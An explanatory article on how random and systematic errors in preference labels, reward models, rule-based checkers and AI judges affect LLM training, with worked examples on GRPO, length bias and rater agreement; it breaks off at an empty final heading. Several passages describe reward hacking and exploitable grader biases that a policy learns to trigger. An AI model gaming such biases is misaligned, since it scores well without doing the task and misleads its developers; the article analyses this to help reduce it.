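# Random and systematic error in training labels, reward signals and AI judges

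## Labels, rewards and judges, and the two ways they can be wrong

Developers train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, in two phases. The model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Then, in post-training, developers show it examples of good responses or score its own attempts, and adjust it so that responses like the good ones become more likely. The examples and scores come from people, programs and, increasingly, other language models, all of which make mistakes. For example, a person who has been labeling for six hours may click the wrong answer, and a program may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

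How much harm an error does depends a good deal on whether it follows a pattern. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but when errors consistently go in the same direction, a learning algorithm learns them because it can't distinguish them from what it is supposed to learn.

### Where labels and scores come from

A training label is the answer a model should learn to give for an example, such as "spam" for an email or 12 for 5 + 7. This works when a question has one right answer, but most of what people ask a chatbot does not, so developers ask for comparisons. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and records which one is better, and that record is called a pairwise preference label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call it "a situated record of comparative judgment" and warn against reading it as a direct measurement of quality.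 Raters often mark their preference on a scale of five or eight steps, but training usually keeps only which response they preferred, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The preferred response may still be a bad answer if the other one was worse.

People cannot score the enormous number of responses that a model produces during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two such numbers into a probability:

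P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded labels as closely as possible, without taking into account why a rater chose A. If a feature of the responses helps predict the labels, training pushes the reward model to give points for it, whether or not it has anything to do with quality.

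In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them. In the last step, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that scored well. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and pushing the policy too far towards high scores makes its responses worse.

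Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a frontier AI model costs less than a cent. AI feedback uses a language model to compare responses instead of a person. The approach became popular with Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which a language model reads a prompt, a written principle and two responses marked (A) and (B), and picks the one that better fits the principle. Anthropic advertised that this needs "far fewer human labels".

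A language model in this role is an AI judge. It can produce preference labels for training a reward model, or it can score the policy's responses directly. For open-ended tasks, developers often give it a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its criteria include whether the response has exactly five artifacts and whether each comes from a different culture and period. The judge scores the response on each criterion, and a formula combines the scores into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes the drawback that training now depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

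Some tasks need no judge. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a checker extracts the final answer to a maths problem and compares it with the answer key, or runs the policy's code against a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the report that popularised the method, used only rule-based rewards of this kind for reasoning tasks. The company had found that reward models are prone to reward hacking at large scale, meaning that the policy scores highly without doing the task. Checkers also make mistakes, as the rejected "0.5" shows, but many people have assumed that they are hard to game.

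*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sorts the automatic sources of reward into the same three groups: learned reward models, rule-based checks and AI judges. Here, "grader" means any of these or a human rater.

### How a score becomes a push

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If the policy gets a question right every time, one more right answer is no news; if it nearly always fails, a success is worth a lot. Many current systems deal with this by scoring each response against others to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of responses, 16 per question in the case of DeepSeek-R1, and the grader scores them all. The group-relative advantage of response i is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (the typical distance of a reward from that average):

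Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gives responses above the average a positive advantage, and training makes them more likely. Responses below the average get a negative advantage and become less likely. *OR Else* (2026) points out that GRPO is attractive in practice because developers don't have to train and store a critic, an extra model that estimates how much reward to expect.

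Suppose 4 of 16 responses are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the grader accepts one wrong response by accident, all five rewarded responses have an advantage of +1.48. The wrong response is then reinforced as strongly as the right ones, which are reinforced less than before. If the grader accepts all 16, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question, however many of the answers were wrong.

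### Random error and systematic error

A score is wrong when it differs from the true reward, which is the score an error-free grader would give. Nobody has such a grader for most tasks. A false positive is a wrong response that the grader rewards, and a false negative is a right response that it doesn't reward. A wrong preference label combines both errors, because it credits the worse response instead of the better one.

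The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that get a reward, not the share of rewards that go to wrong responses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses to a hard problem set are right, and a checker accepts all of them and 10% of the wrong ones. It rewards 100 right responses and 90 wrong ones, so nearly half of its rewards are false even though its false positive rate is 10%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, combines the false positive and false negative rates into a single number, J, by subtracting both from one. For random errors, J is the share of the true signal that remains. This checker's J is 0.9, so if its errors were random, 90% of the signal would remain.

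The distinction between random and systematic errors follows *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). An error is random if, given the true reward, it does not depend on the question or the response. A grader's errors can be random even if it rejects right responses more often than it accepts wrong ones, as long as chance alone determines which right responses it rejects. An error is systematic, or a bias, if it depends on some property of the question or response, such as its length, its format or a particular keyword.

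During training, random error leaves the false positive and false negative rates unchanged, because nothing the policy writes can affect its chance of being misjudged. Systematic error can change these rates, because the policy can learn to avoid what triggers false negatives and produce what triggers false positives. An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. Some systematic errors, such as a wrong answer key for one set of geometry problems, are not exploitable because the policy cannot choose which problems it is asked.

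An error can be systematic without occurring every time. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers that open with a confident phrase and 5% of other wrong answers, it is biased towards confident openings, even though we can't predict any single verdict with certainty.

Raters can make systematic errors even when they work independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that stressful working conditions may shift what raters prefer. If the shifts vary from rater to rater and centre on a stable preference, they behave like ordinary noise, but if most raters shift the same way, no amount of averaging will remove the shift.

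For example, two sets of labels for the same 10,000 preference pairs could each be 20% wrong in different ways. One response in each pair really is better, and the better response is the longer one in exactly half the pairs, so length is unrelated to quality. In the first set, 2,000 labels are flipped at random, half of them in pairs where the better response is longer and half in pairs where it is shorter. In the second set, all 2,000 flipped labels are in pairs where the worse response is longer.

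| | Flipped at random | Flipped only where the worse response is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, of 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong labels among the 5,000 pairs where the better response is longer | 1,000 | 0 |
| Wrong labels among the 5,000 pairs where the worse response is longer | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Pairs in which the label favours the longer response | 5,000 | 7,000 |

Both sets are 80% accurate. In the first, the better response wins four times in five whether it is long or short. The longer response wins half the time, as it should, so giving points for length doesn't help a reward model fit the labels. With more labels, the errors average out. In the second set, the longer response wins 70% of the time. A reward model that gives points for length will fit these labels better than one that does not, so training teaches it a false preference for length. More labels of this kind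 strengthen that preference.

An ordinary quality check would miss this. Someone who rechecked 500 pairs from each set would find about 100 wrong labels in each and might reasonably conclude that the sets were equally good. They would see the difference only if they sorted the pairs by length, which they would have no reason to do unless they already suspected that length affected the labels.

DeepSeek guarded against both kinds of error when it built its helpfulness reward model. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair of responses four times, and the company averaged the verdicts to reduce random error. It shuffled which response came first, so that a bias towards the first position would not consistently favour the same response. It also kept the chosen and rejected responses comparable in length across the whole set of 66,000 pairs. The last two steps work because developers already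 suspected that position and length could bias the judge. Any bias that nobody thought to balance would have affected the labels.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data is the reverse. The rule is only approximate, because human raters also share some biases, such as a preference for long answers and for answers that flatter them. But it explains how AI labels can look cleaner than human ones and still be riskier to train on.

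The difference between random and systematic error matters more now that models so often grade other models, including their own successors. Anthropic writes in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude produces rankings of possible responses that can be used to train future versions. One judge's bias can then recur in the same direction across millions of labels, and the model that learns from them may already share that bias.

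### Wrong relative to what

All of this assumes a true reward, which somebody has to choose. Gupta and Joshi call the reward a designer intends "already a choice". Suppose a response reaches the right answer to a maths problem through two errors that cancel out. Rewarding it is correct if the target is a correct final answer, but a false positive if the target is valid reasoning.

Whether the 2,000 flipped labels in the length example are wrong also depends on what the 10,000 labels are meant to capture. If they are meant to capture which response is more accurate and useful, the flipped labels are systematic errors. If they are meant to capture which response users would pick, and users do like long responses, the flipped labels are correct and changing them would lose information.

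Whether disagreement between raters counts as error also depends on the target. Say that 70 of 100 raters find a joke offensive and 30 do not. If the target is a company's written content policy, and the policy clearly covers the joke, the 30 have made a mistake. If the target is how people receive the joke, the 30 responses are part of what should be measured, and a single label would be wrong because it leaves them out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research that takes the second view, including work showing that raters' beliefs and identities affect what they label as toxic, and methods that keep dissenting views separate instead of taking a majority vote.

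When a model learns the wrong thing, the grader may have applied the criterion badly, or the criterion itself may have been wrong. Gupta and Joshi call these verifier error and specification error, and point out that a better judge fixes only verifier error. The choice of target also determines what an audit can find. If the people who re-examine the second set of 10,000 pairs share the original raters' preference for long answers, they will agree with the flipped labels and report that the data are clean.

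## Work out what each kind of error does to training

Random classification noise is the simplest model of wrong labels. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduces it with the story of a new customs official who has to learn to recognise smugglers. For a while, colleagues search every traveller and tell the official who was smuggling, but some of what the official hears is wrong. Each label is independently switched to the opposite one with the same probability, written η (eta), whoever the traveller is.

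If the labels were perfect, the official could drop any rule at its first mistake. With 1,000 candidate rules, one of them correct, 55 searches would be enough for the official to be 98% sure of ending up with a rule that is right at least 80% of the time. But a single wrong label can make the official throw out the correct rule. Angluin and Laird's solution is to keep the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

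To see why this works, take a rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, which happens with probability d(1 − η), or if the rule is right and the label is flipped, which happens with probability (1 − d)η. Adding the two gives:

disagreement rate = η + (1 − 2η) × d

If η is 30%, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, a rule that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 34%, and a rule that is wrong 20% of the time disagrees with 38%. The better rule always has the lower disagreement rate as long as η is below one half. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) points out that this is true even when none of the candidates is exactly right. At η = 50%, every rule disagrees with half the labels and the official learns nothing, and above 50% the worst rule has the lowest disagreement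 rate.

The price is more data. With 30% of labels flipped, the gap between the perfect rule and the rule that is wrong 10% of the time shrinks from 10 points to 4. Sampling error only falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap 0.4 times as wide takes 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many labels. Diochnos proves that this many are enough:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε² (1 − 2η)²)

Here N is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate the official will tolerate, and δ is the acceptable chance of getting a worse rule. For the official, N = 1,000, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02.

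| Labels flipped (η) | Share of the gap that remains (1 − 2η) | Searches that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 900 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1,600 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 3,600 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 14,400 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 57,600 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 1,440,000 |

These are upper bounds, so fewer searches may be enough. But they show that flipping 20% of labels makes learning somewhat harder, while flipping 49% makes it impractical.

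The theorem covers the number of labels needed but not the computing time. Angluin and Laird also proved that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can be computationally intractable, even for very simple kinds of rule. Neural networks don't search through all the rules they could represent, so the theorem alone does not guarantee that they will learn well despite random flips.

### Neural networks and massive label noise

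Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested this on image classifiers. Earlier experiments had replaced correct labels with wrong ones. Rolnick and colleagues kept the correct labels and, for each correctly labeled image, added a number of images with labels drawn at random. They then trained ordinary networks, without any special method for handling noise, and measured accuracy on a clean test set.

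On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network trained on 100 random labels for every clean one was over 90% accurate. Only about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was over 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On the much harder ImageNet, with five random labels per clean one, the right label was among the network's top five guesses over 70% of the time. Bigger networks generally lost less accuracy, while a perceptron, the simplest network tested, fell to 40% on MNIST at the highest proportion of random labels.

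More noise required more data, roughly as much as theory predicts. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. Counting the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000 examples, a 23-fold increase. The remaining share of the signal falls from 1/11 to 1/51, so the square rule predicts an increase of (51/11)², or about 21-fold.

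Training averages the corrections from a batch of examples before it changes the network. The corrections from random labels point in all directions and roughly cancel within a batch, while those from correct labels point the same way. As expected, the researchers found that larger batches made the networks more robust to random labels. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, adding noise no longer reduced accuracy.

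They then made the errors less uniform by concentrating each digit's wrong labels on particular other digits, until the most common wrong label was as frequent as the correct one. There were 20 noisy labels for each clean one throughout. Accuracy hardly changed until the two labels were almost equally frequent. So with ten classes, wrong labels can heavily outnumber correct ones as long as no single wrong label is as common as the correct one.

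These results often reassure people more than they should, and they have since been used in arguments about AI safety. Wrong labels in the experiments could depend on the digit but not on the particular image, so a smudged 7 was no more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one. Rolnick and colleagues say that they studied only non-adversarial noise, and that clean labels always did better than the same number of noisy ones. They did not test errors that depend on a feature of the individual example, such as the length of a response.

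### Errors that fall unevenly

Real labelers make more mistakes on some examples than on others. Angluin and Laird give a small case in which choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels therefore fails. Item A makes up 10% of examples and item B makes up 90%, and both are truly positive. Labelers mislabel A 60% of the time and B 48% of the time, so 49.2% of all labels are wrong, which is below one half. The correct rule, "both are positive", disagrees with 49.2% of labels. The wrong rule, "only B is positive", disagrees with 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 47.2%. With more data, a learner that uses this method becomes more likely to choose the wrong rule.

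Most of the labels for item a are wrong, which the overall error rate doesn't show. Theorists therefore often assume bounded noise, also called Massart noise, in which the chance that a label is flipped can vary between examples but never exceeds a fixed limit below one half. A looser version, Tsybakov noise, lets the flip rate come arbitrarily close to one half as long as such examples are rare. Both count as systematic errors because the flip rate depends on the example.

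Under bounded noise, a perfect rule still has the lowest expected disagreement with the labels, but imperfect rules can be ranked in the wrong order. A mistake on an example with flip rate η adds an average of only 1 − 2η to a rule's count of disagreements, so mistakes on noisier examples raise the count less. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 5% of labels wrong, and half are hard, with 45% wrong. Rule A makes mistakes on 10% of all questions, all of them easy, which adds 0.10 × 0.9, or 9 points, to its disagreement rate. Rule B makes mistakes on 30% of all questions, all of them hard, which adds only 0.30 × 0.1, or 3 points. Rule B therefore scores better on the noisy labels, although it is wrong three times as often. Real models are rarely perfect, so this reordering matters more in practice than the guarantee about the perfect rule.

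The assumption that labels are wrong less than half the time can also fail. Diochnos notes that when an earlier model produces the labels, it may be wrong more than half the time in some parts of the domain. This is a realistic worry for AI labels, even when their overall accuracy is high.

The placement of errors matters most clearly when an adversary chooses them. If the labels at risk are picked at random and the adversary only decides which of those to flip, Diochnos shows that the result is no worse than flipping them all, because every label left alone is evidence for the correct rule. But if the adversary can choose which labels to attack, a small share of wrong labels can cause mistakes that more data won't fix. In an example he constructs, the learner has to give one answer to each group of similar inputs. The adversary takes groups that make up about 10% of the data and flips just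 over half of their labels. Slightly more than 5% of all labels are then wrong, and the learner gets the whole 10% wrong however much data it has. Random errors can't do this even when they affect 40% of labels.

Errors can also do damage when most labels are correct for every kind of pair. In the length example from the previous section, 40% of the labels were wrong in pairs where the worse response was longer. A reward model is trained to fit how often the better response wins, not only which response wins more often. Where the better response is shorter, it wins 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4. Where the better response is longer, it wins every time, so training pushes the gap much higher. The reward model can fit both only by raising scores for length. It could still rank every pair in the dataset correctly, but a policy trained against its scores would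 get higher scores by writing longer answers.

### The signal left in a noisy reward

A grader that hands out rewards usually has different false positive and false negative rates (FPR and FNR), so a single flip rate is not enough to describe it. If its errors are random, a wrong response earns 1 with probability FPR and otherwise 0, so its average reward is FPR. A right response earns 1 unless the grader rejects it, so its average reward is 1 − FNR. One line covers both cases:

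E[observed reward | true reward] = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × true reward = FPR + J × true reward

E[…] is the average, and the bar means "given". Setting the true reward to 0 gives FPR, and setting it to 1 gives 1 − FNR. If both error rates equal η, J is 1 − 2η, the same factor that shrank the gap between the customs official's rules. When the rates differ, the requirement that η be below one half becomes that the two rates must add up to less than one. A checker that rejects 60% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones has a J of 0.35, so it is still usable.

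Suppose a grader has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, so J is 0.7, and the policy gets a question right 25% of the time. With true rewards, the average is 0.25, so a right response scores 0.75 above average and a wrong one 0.25 below. With observed rewards, right responses earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the average is 0.275. Right responses are then 0.525 above average and wrong ones 0.175 below, which is exactly 0.7 times the true values. The false positive rate adds the same 0.1 to every response's expected reward, and, as Gupta and Joshi explain, subtracting the group average removes it.

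Random errors therefore shrink the average update without changing its direction. A single update can still reinforce a wrong response that the grader happens to accept, but these errors cancel over many updates. If J is zero, training has no signal to learn from, and if J is negative, training makes wrong answers more likely, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives for GRPO.

The derivation fails for systematic errors because the false positive rate varies between responses. The judge described earlier accepts 30% of wrong answers that open confidently and 5% of other wrong answers. When the policy's answer is wrong, a confident opening therefore raises its average reward by 0.25. This pushes the update towards confident openings, and subtracting the average reward doesn't remove the push, because only some responses get the bonus.

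### Noise and bias in the gradient

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. At each step, an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent uses a small batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little the other way. The estimate is imprecise because the batch is small.

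Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, split each estimate into three parts:

estimated gradient = true gradient + bias + noise

The noise averages to zero and the bias does not. They then bound the size of the true gradient during training, which would be zero at a point where no small change reduces the true loss. In the simplest case, where the size of the bias has a fixed limit, the bound is:

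average squared gradient ≤ 2F/(γT) + γLσ² + ζ²

F is how far the loss starts above its minimum, T is the number of steps and γ is the step size. L measures how quickly the gradient can change, σ² is the variance of the noise and ζ is the maximum size of the bias. Training for longer reduces the first term. Smaller steps reduce the second, and so do larger batches, because they lower σ². None of these changes affects the last term, ζ². Ajalloeian and Stich show that a better proof could not remove this term, because training can stop at a point where the true gradient is as large as the bias and exactly cancels it.

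For example, let w be the number of points a reward model gives for length, let the right value be 0, and let the true loss be w²/2, whose gradient is w. Biased labels shift the average estimated gradient to w − 0.2, so w settles around 0.2. If each gradient estimate also has noise with a standard deviation of 1, a step size of 0.1 makes w vary by about 0.23 either side of 0.2, which would make the bias hard to notice. A step size of 0.001 reduces that variation to about 0.02, but w still settles around 0.2 instead of 0.

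Ajalloeian and Stich found much the same on a ten-parameter problem. They added a constant bias of 0, 0.001 or 0.1 to the gradient, with and without random noise. A small bias affected the final result only when there was no noise. Otherwise, the noise determined how close training got to the solution. A developer who removes random errors may therefore uncover a bias that was already there.

Some biases slow training but do no lasting harm. If the bias is always a fixed fraction of the true gradient, and that fraction is less than one, the bias fades as training approaches the solution, so training still gets there. Random flips cause this kind of bias. They shrink the gradient to J times its true size, which amounts to subtracting a fraction 1 − J of it, so for any J above zero the gradient still points in the right direction.

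At the other extreme, a bias can be larger than the gradient it opposes. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of a loss that rises with a constant slope of 1 on either side of its minimum. Adding a constant bias of −2 to the gradient turns a slope of +1 into −1, so on that side the parameter moves away from the minimum forever, at any step size.

### How a small bias overtakes the noise

A bias far too small to notice in any single step can still decide the outcome. Suppose each step adds independent random noise of size 1 and a bias of 0.02. The noise partly cancels across steps. Its variances add up, so after T steps the typical size of the total noise is √T. The bias always points the same way, so it adds up to 0.02 × T.

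| Steps (T) | Accumulated noise (√T) | Accumulated bias (0.02 × T) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 250,000 | 500 | 5,000 |

If each step has a bias of 0.02 and noise of 1, the accumulated bias is too small to notice after 100 steps, equals the accumulated noise after 2,500, and is ten times larger than the noise after 250,000. In general, the two are equal after (noise/bias)² steps, so a bias half as large takes four times as many steps to equal the noise. For the same reason, an auditor who examines a few hundred individual scores has little chance of detecting a bias of this size.

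The sum assumes that nothing counteracts the bias. In the length example, the true loss pulled w back towards 0, and the bias stopped moving it at 0.2. The table better describes habits that don't affect the true reward, such as a harmless stock phrase that a judge slightly prefers. The true reward does nothing to stop such a phrase from spreading.

### Repeated errors

The √T rule also assumes that each step's error is independent, which is roughly true when developers use every label once. Further passes through the same labels don't average out their errors, because each label's error repeats on every pass. If developers use 10,000 labels 25 times each, training still takes 250,000 steps, but the accumulated noise is 25 × √10,000, or 2,500, instead of √250,000, or 500.

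A large network can also memorize individual wrong labels. Rolnick and colleagues cite earlier work showing that networks can fit even random inputs. Their own networks still did well, and reusing the same images for the noisy labels instead of taking new ones made almost no difference. But these networks had plenty of clean labels, and accuracy fell sharply when the number of clean labels was below a critical level.

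Reinforcement learning produces new responses at every step, but they don't average out the grader's errors if it makes the same mistake each time. A checker that rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2" will reject it whenever the question comes up. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight responses to the same question, although part of this may only reflect the question's difficulty. With that much correlation, the average of eight verdicts is about as reliable as the average of 1.7 independent ones.

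### Clipping, normalisation and penalties

Training algorithms also process the gradient or the reward before they use it, which can change the effect of random errors. Gradient clipping, for example, caps the size of each gradient so that no single step is too large. If nine examples each have a gradient of −1 and a tenth has a gradient of +10, the average is +0.1. Clipping each gradient to a maximum size of 1 changes the average to −0.8, which points the opposite way, because the noise no longer averages to zero. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) calls this an "unavoidable bias" and shows that it can alter both the size and the direction of the average gradient.

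The effect is usually milder than this because developers often clip the gradient of a whole batch, which tends to be less lopsided than that of a single example. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) proves that the clipped gradient still leads downhill on average if the noise has an upper limit and the cap is high enough relative to that limit. A particular training run may not meet those conditions.

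GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. When true rewards are nearly all the same, random errors usually raise that standard deviation, so the fraction of the signal that remains is smaller than J. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) derives the extra factor. With the grader above, whose J is 0.7, and large groups of responses, 68% of the signal remains instead of 70% when the policy succeeds 25% of the time. But if the policy succeeds only 1% of the time, the standard deviation triples, from about 0.10 to 0.31, and only 23% of the signal remains. The same grader is therefore much less useful on hard questions, where successes are rare and the policy could learn the most from each one.

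When training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, random errors lower accuracy in a way that longer training doesn't fix. The errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the two balance closer to the starting policy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO with such a penalty still improves on its starting point under random errors, as long as J is positive, but settles at a strictly lower accuracy than it would with clean rewards.

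If the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, training has multiplied the odds of a right answer by e^(J/β) at the balance point, where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5, a policy that starts at 25% accuracy ends at 71% with clean rewards and at 57% with a J of 0.7. Lowering β to 0.35 would bring it back to 71%, but a weaker penalty also lets the policy move further toward any systematic error in the same rewards.

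## Collect human labels and separate mistakes from disagreement

The formulas in the previous section require error rates, which developers usually have to estimate without an answer key. A single label per item doesn't show how often raters make mistakes, so developers ask several people to label the same items, then compare the answers. When two raters choose different labels, one may have made a mistake, or they may have read the item differently or want different things from a response.

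### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree on most items by chance. For *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of news passages that may trigger cognitive biases, two trained annotators read the same 50 articles. One marked the bandwagon effect in three articles and the other in four, and they agreed on 45 of the 50, or 90%. But two people who marked three and four articles at random would agree on 87% on average, because both would leave most articles unmarked.

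Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the bandwagon effect, kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. Fleiss' kappa is a related statistic for more than two raters.

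Kappa doesn't distinguish random from systematic disagreement. The same two annotators had a kappa of 0.47 for negativity bias, which one marked in 24 articles and the other in 11. Those figures are possible only if the second annotator's 11 articles were all among the first's 24, so all 13 disagreements went the same way. The annotators had different thresholds, and a clearer definition would probably help more than extra labels.

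A bias that raters share is worse, because it raises kappa. Suppose two raters each choose the better response in 80% of preference pairs. If their errors are random and independent, they agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), and with chance agreement at 50%, kappa is 0.36. If they instead both wrongly choose the longer response in the same 20% of pairs, they agree every time and kappa is 1, so a developer who hired the pair with the higher kappa would hire the biased raters.

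Annotators with similar backgrounds can also agree because they share an interpretation, which may not be the right one. In *COBIAS* (2024), annotators who judged whether added context was relevant to a sentence had a kappa of −0.08, and interviews showed that they had different ideas of what counted as context. New annotators reached 0.71, which the paper attributes to their all being computer scientists.

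### Estimate each rater's error rates

If one rater is careful and two are careless, a majority vote lets the careless ones overrule the careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model that addresses this problem. They wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater chooses each label for each true label. With two possible labels, the matrix reduces to a false positive rate and a false negative rate.

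*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the algorithm's two steps. The first uses the current error rates to calculate how likely each label is to be the true one for each item. The second uses those probabilities to update the error rates and the overall share of each label. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing significantly.

Suppose raters A, B and C label the same 1,000 comments as harmful or acceptable. For simplicity, assume that half the comments are harmful and that each rater is equally likely to mislabel either kind, so one error rate describes each rater.

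| How the raters voted | Comments | Chance that the majority is right, first round | Chance that the majority is right, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 470 | 99% | 99% |
| A and B outvote C | 210 | 89% | 95% |
| A and C outvote B | 210 | 89% | 95% |
| B and C outvote A | 110 | 64% | 22% |

The algorithm can start from the majority vote. B and C outvote A on 110 comments, so A's first estimated error rate is 11%. B's and C's are both 21%. When B and C outvote A, either they are right and A is wrong (0.79 × 0.79 × 0.11 = 0.069), or A is right and they are both wrong (0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039). The majority is therefore right with probability 0.069 / (0.069 + 0.039), or 64%.

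When these probabilities replace the majority vote, the estimated error rates become 12% for A and 25% for B and C. In the second round, the probability that B and C are right when they both disagree with A falls from 64% to 54%. In the third, it falls just below half, so A's label becomes the more likely one. The estimated error rates eventually settle at 5% for A and 30% for B and C. If the model's assumptions hold, 95% of the final labels are correct, compared with 89% for the majority vote.

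This works without an answer key because how often A, B and C agree gives evidence about how accurate each one is. B and C disagree on 420 comments, while A disagrees with each of them on only 320, as you would expect if A is usually right and the other two make separate mistakes.

But B and C may make the same mistakes, perhaps because both read sarcasm as abuse. Suppose the three raters' error rates are the same as before, but B and C mislabel the same 300 comments. They now agree on every comment, and A disagrees with them on 320. The model fits these votes perfectly by giving B and C an error rate of zero and A an error rate of 32%. Its estimated labels therefore repeat B and C's mistakes, and A, the most accurate rater, appears to be the least accurate. A majority vote would get the same labels wrong, but it wouldn't produce a misleading estimate of A's reliability. *Minimax Optimal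 Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) warns that Dawid and Skene's method is sensitive to wrong assumptions in a way that majority voting is not.

### What correlated raters are worth

Errors that are only partly shared still limit what averaging can do. Say each of n votes has variance v. If the votes are independent, their total has variance nv. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the n(n − 1) covariances each add rv, which brings the total to nv × (1 + (n − 1)r). As *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows, the average is then only as precise as the average of this many independent votes:

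effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine raters with a correlation of r = 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about two, independent raters. A hundred raters with the same correlation would be equivalent to 2.24, and no number of raters could be equivalent to more than 1/r, or 2.27.

The figure of 0.44 is the correlation between the errors of nine AI judges, as measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). People's errors were less correlated on a related task. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.17. However, this estimate takes the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer, so it doesn't count a bias that most people share as an error.

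Even a low correlation between raters greatly increases the number needed for high precision. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to calculate how many raters a developer needs. At a correlation of 0.1, it takes nine people to match the precision of five independent raters and 81 to match nine, and no number of people can match ten independent raters.

Correlation between raters makes their average less precise, but it doesn't determine which way the average is wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressful work causes a shared shift in raters' preferences, and they use invented numbers to compare that shift with the effect of correlation. If 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of response, the overall preference shifts by 3 points, whether or not the raters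 are correlated. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their average is only as precise as that of 48 independent raters, which makes the shift harder to detect.

Nobody knows whether working conditions have this effect on preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but don't test the hypothesis, and most of their evidence of strain comes from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material. They predict that raters who have seen more such material will increasingly favour responses that validate the user unconditionally. Testing this requires records of individual raters that outsiders don't have. A drift in that direction, after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions, would support the hypothesis, while stable labels would weaken it.

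### When disagreement is information

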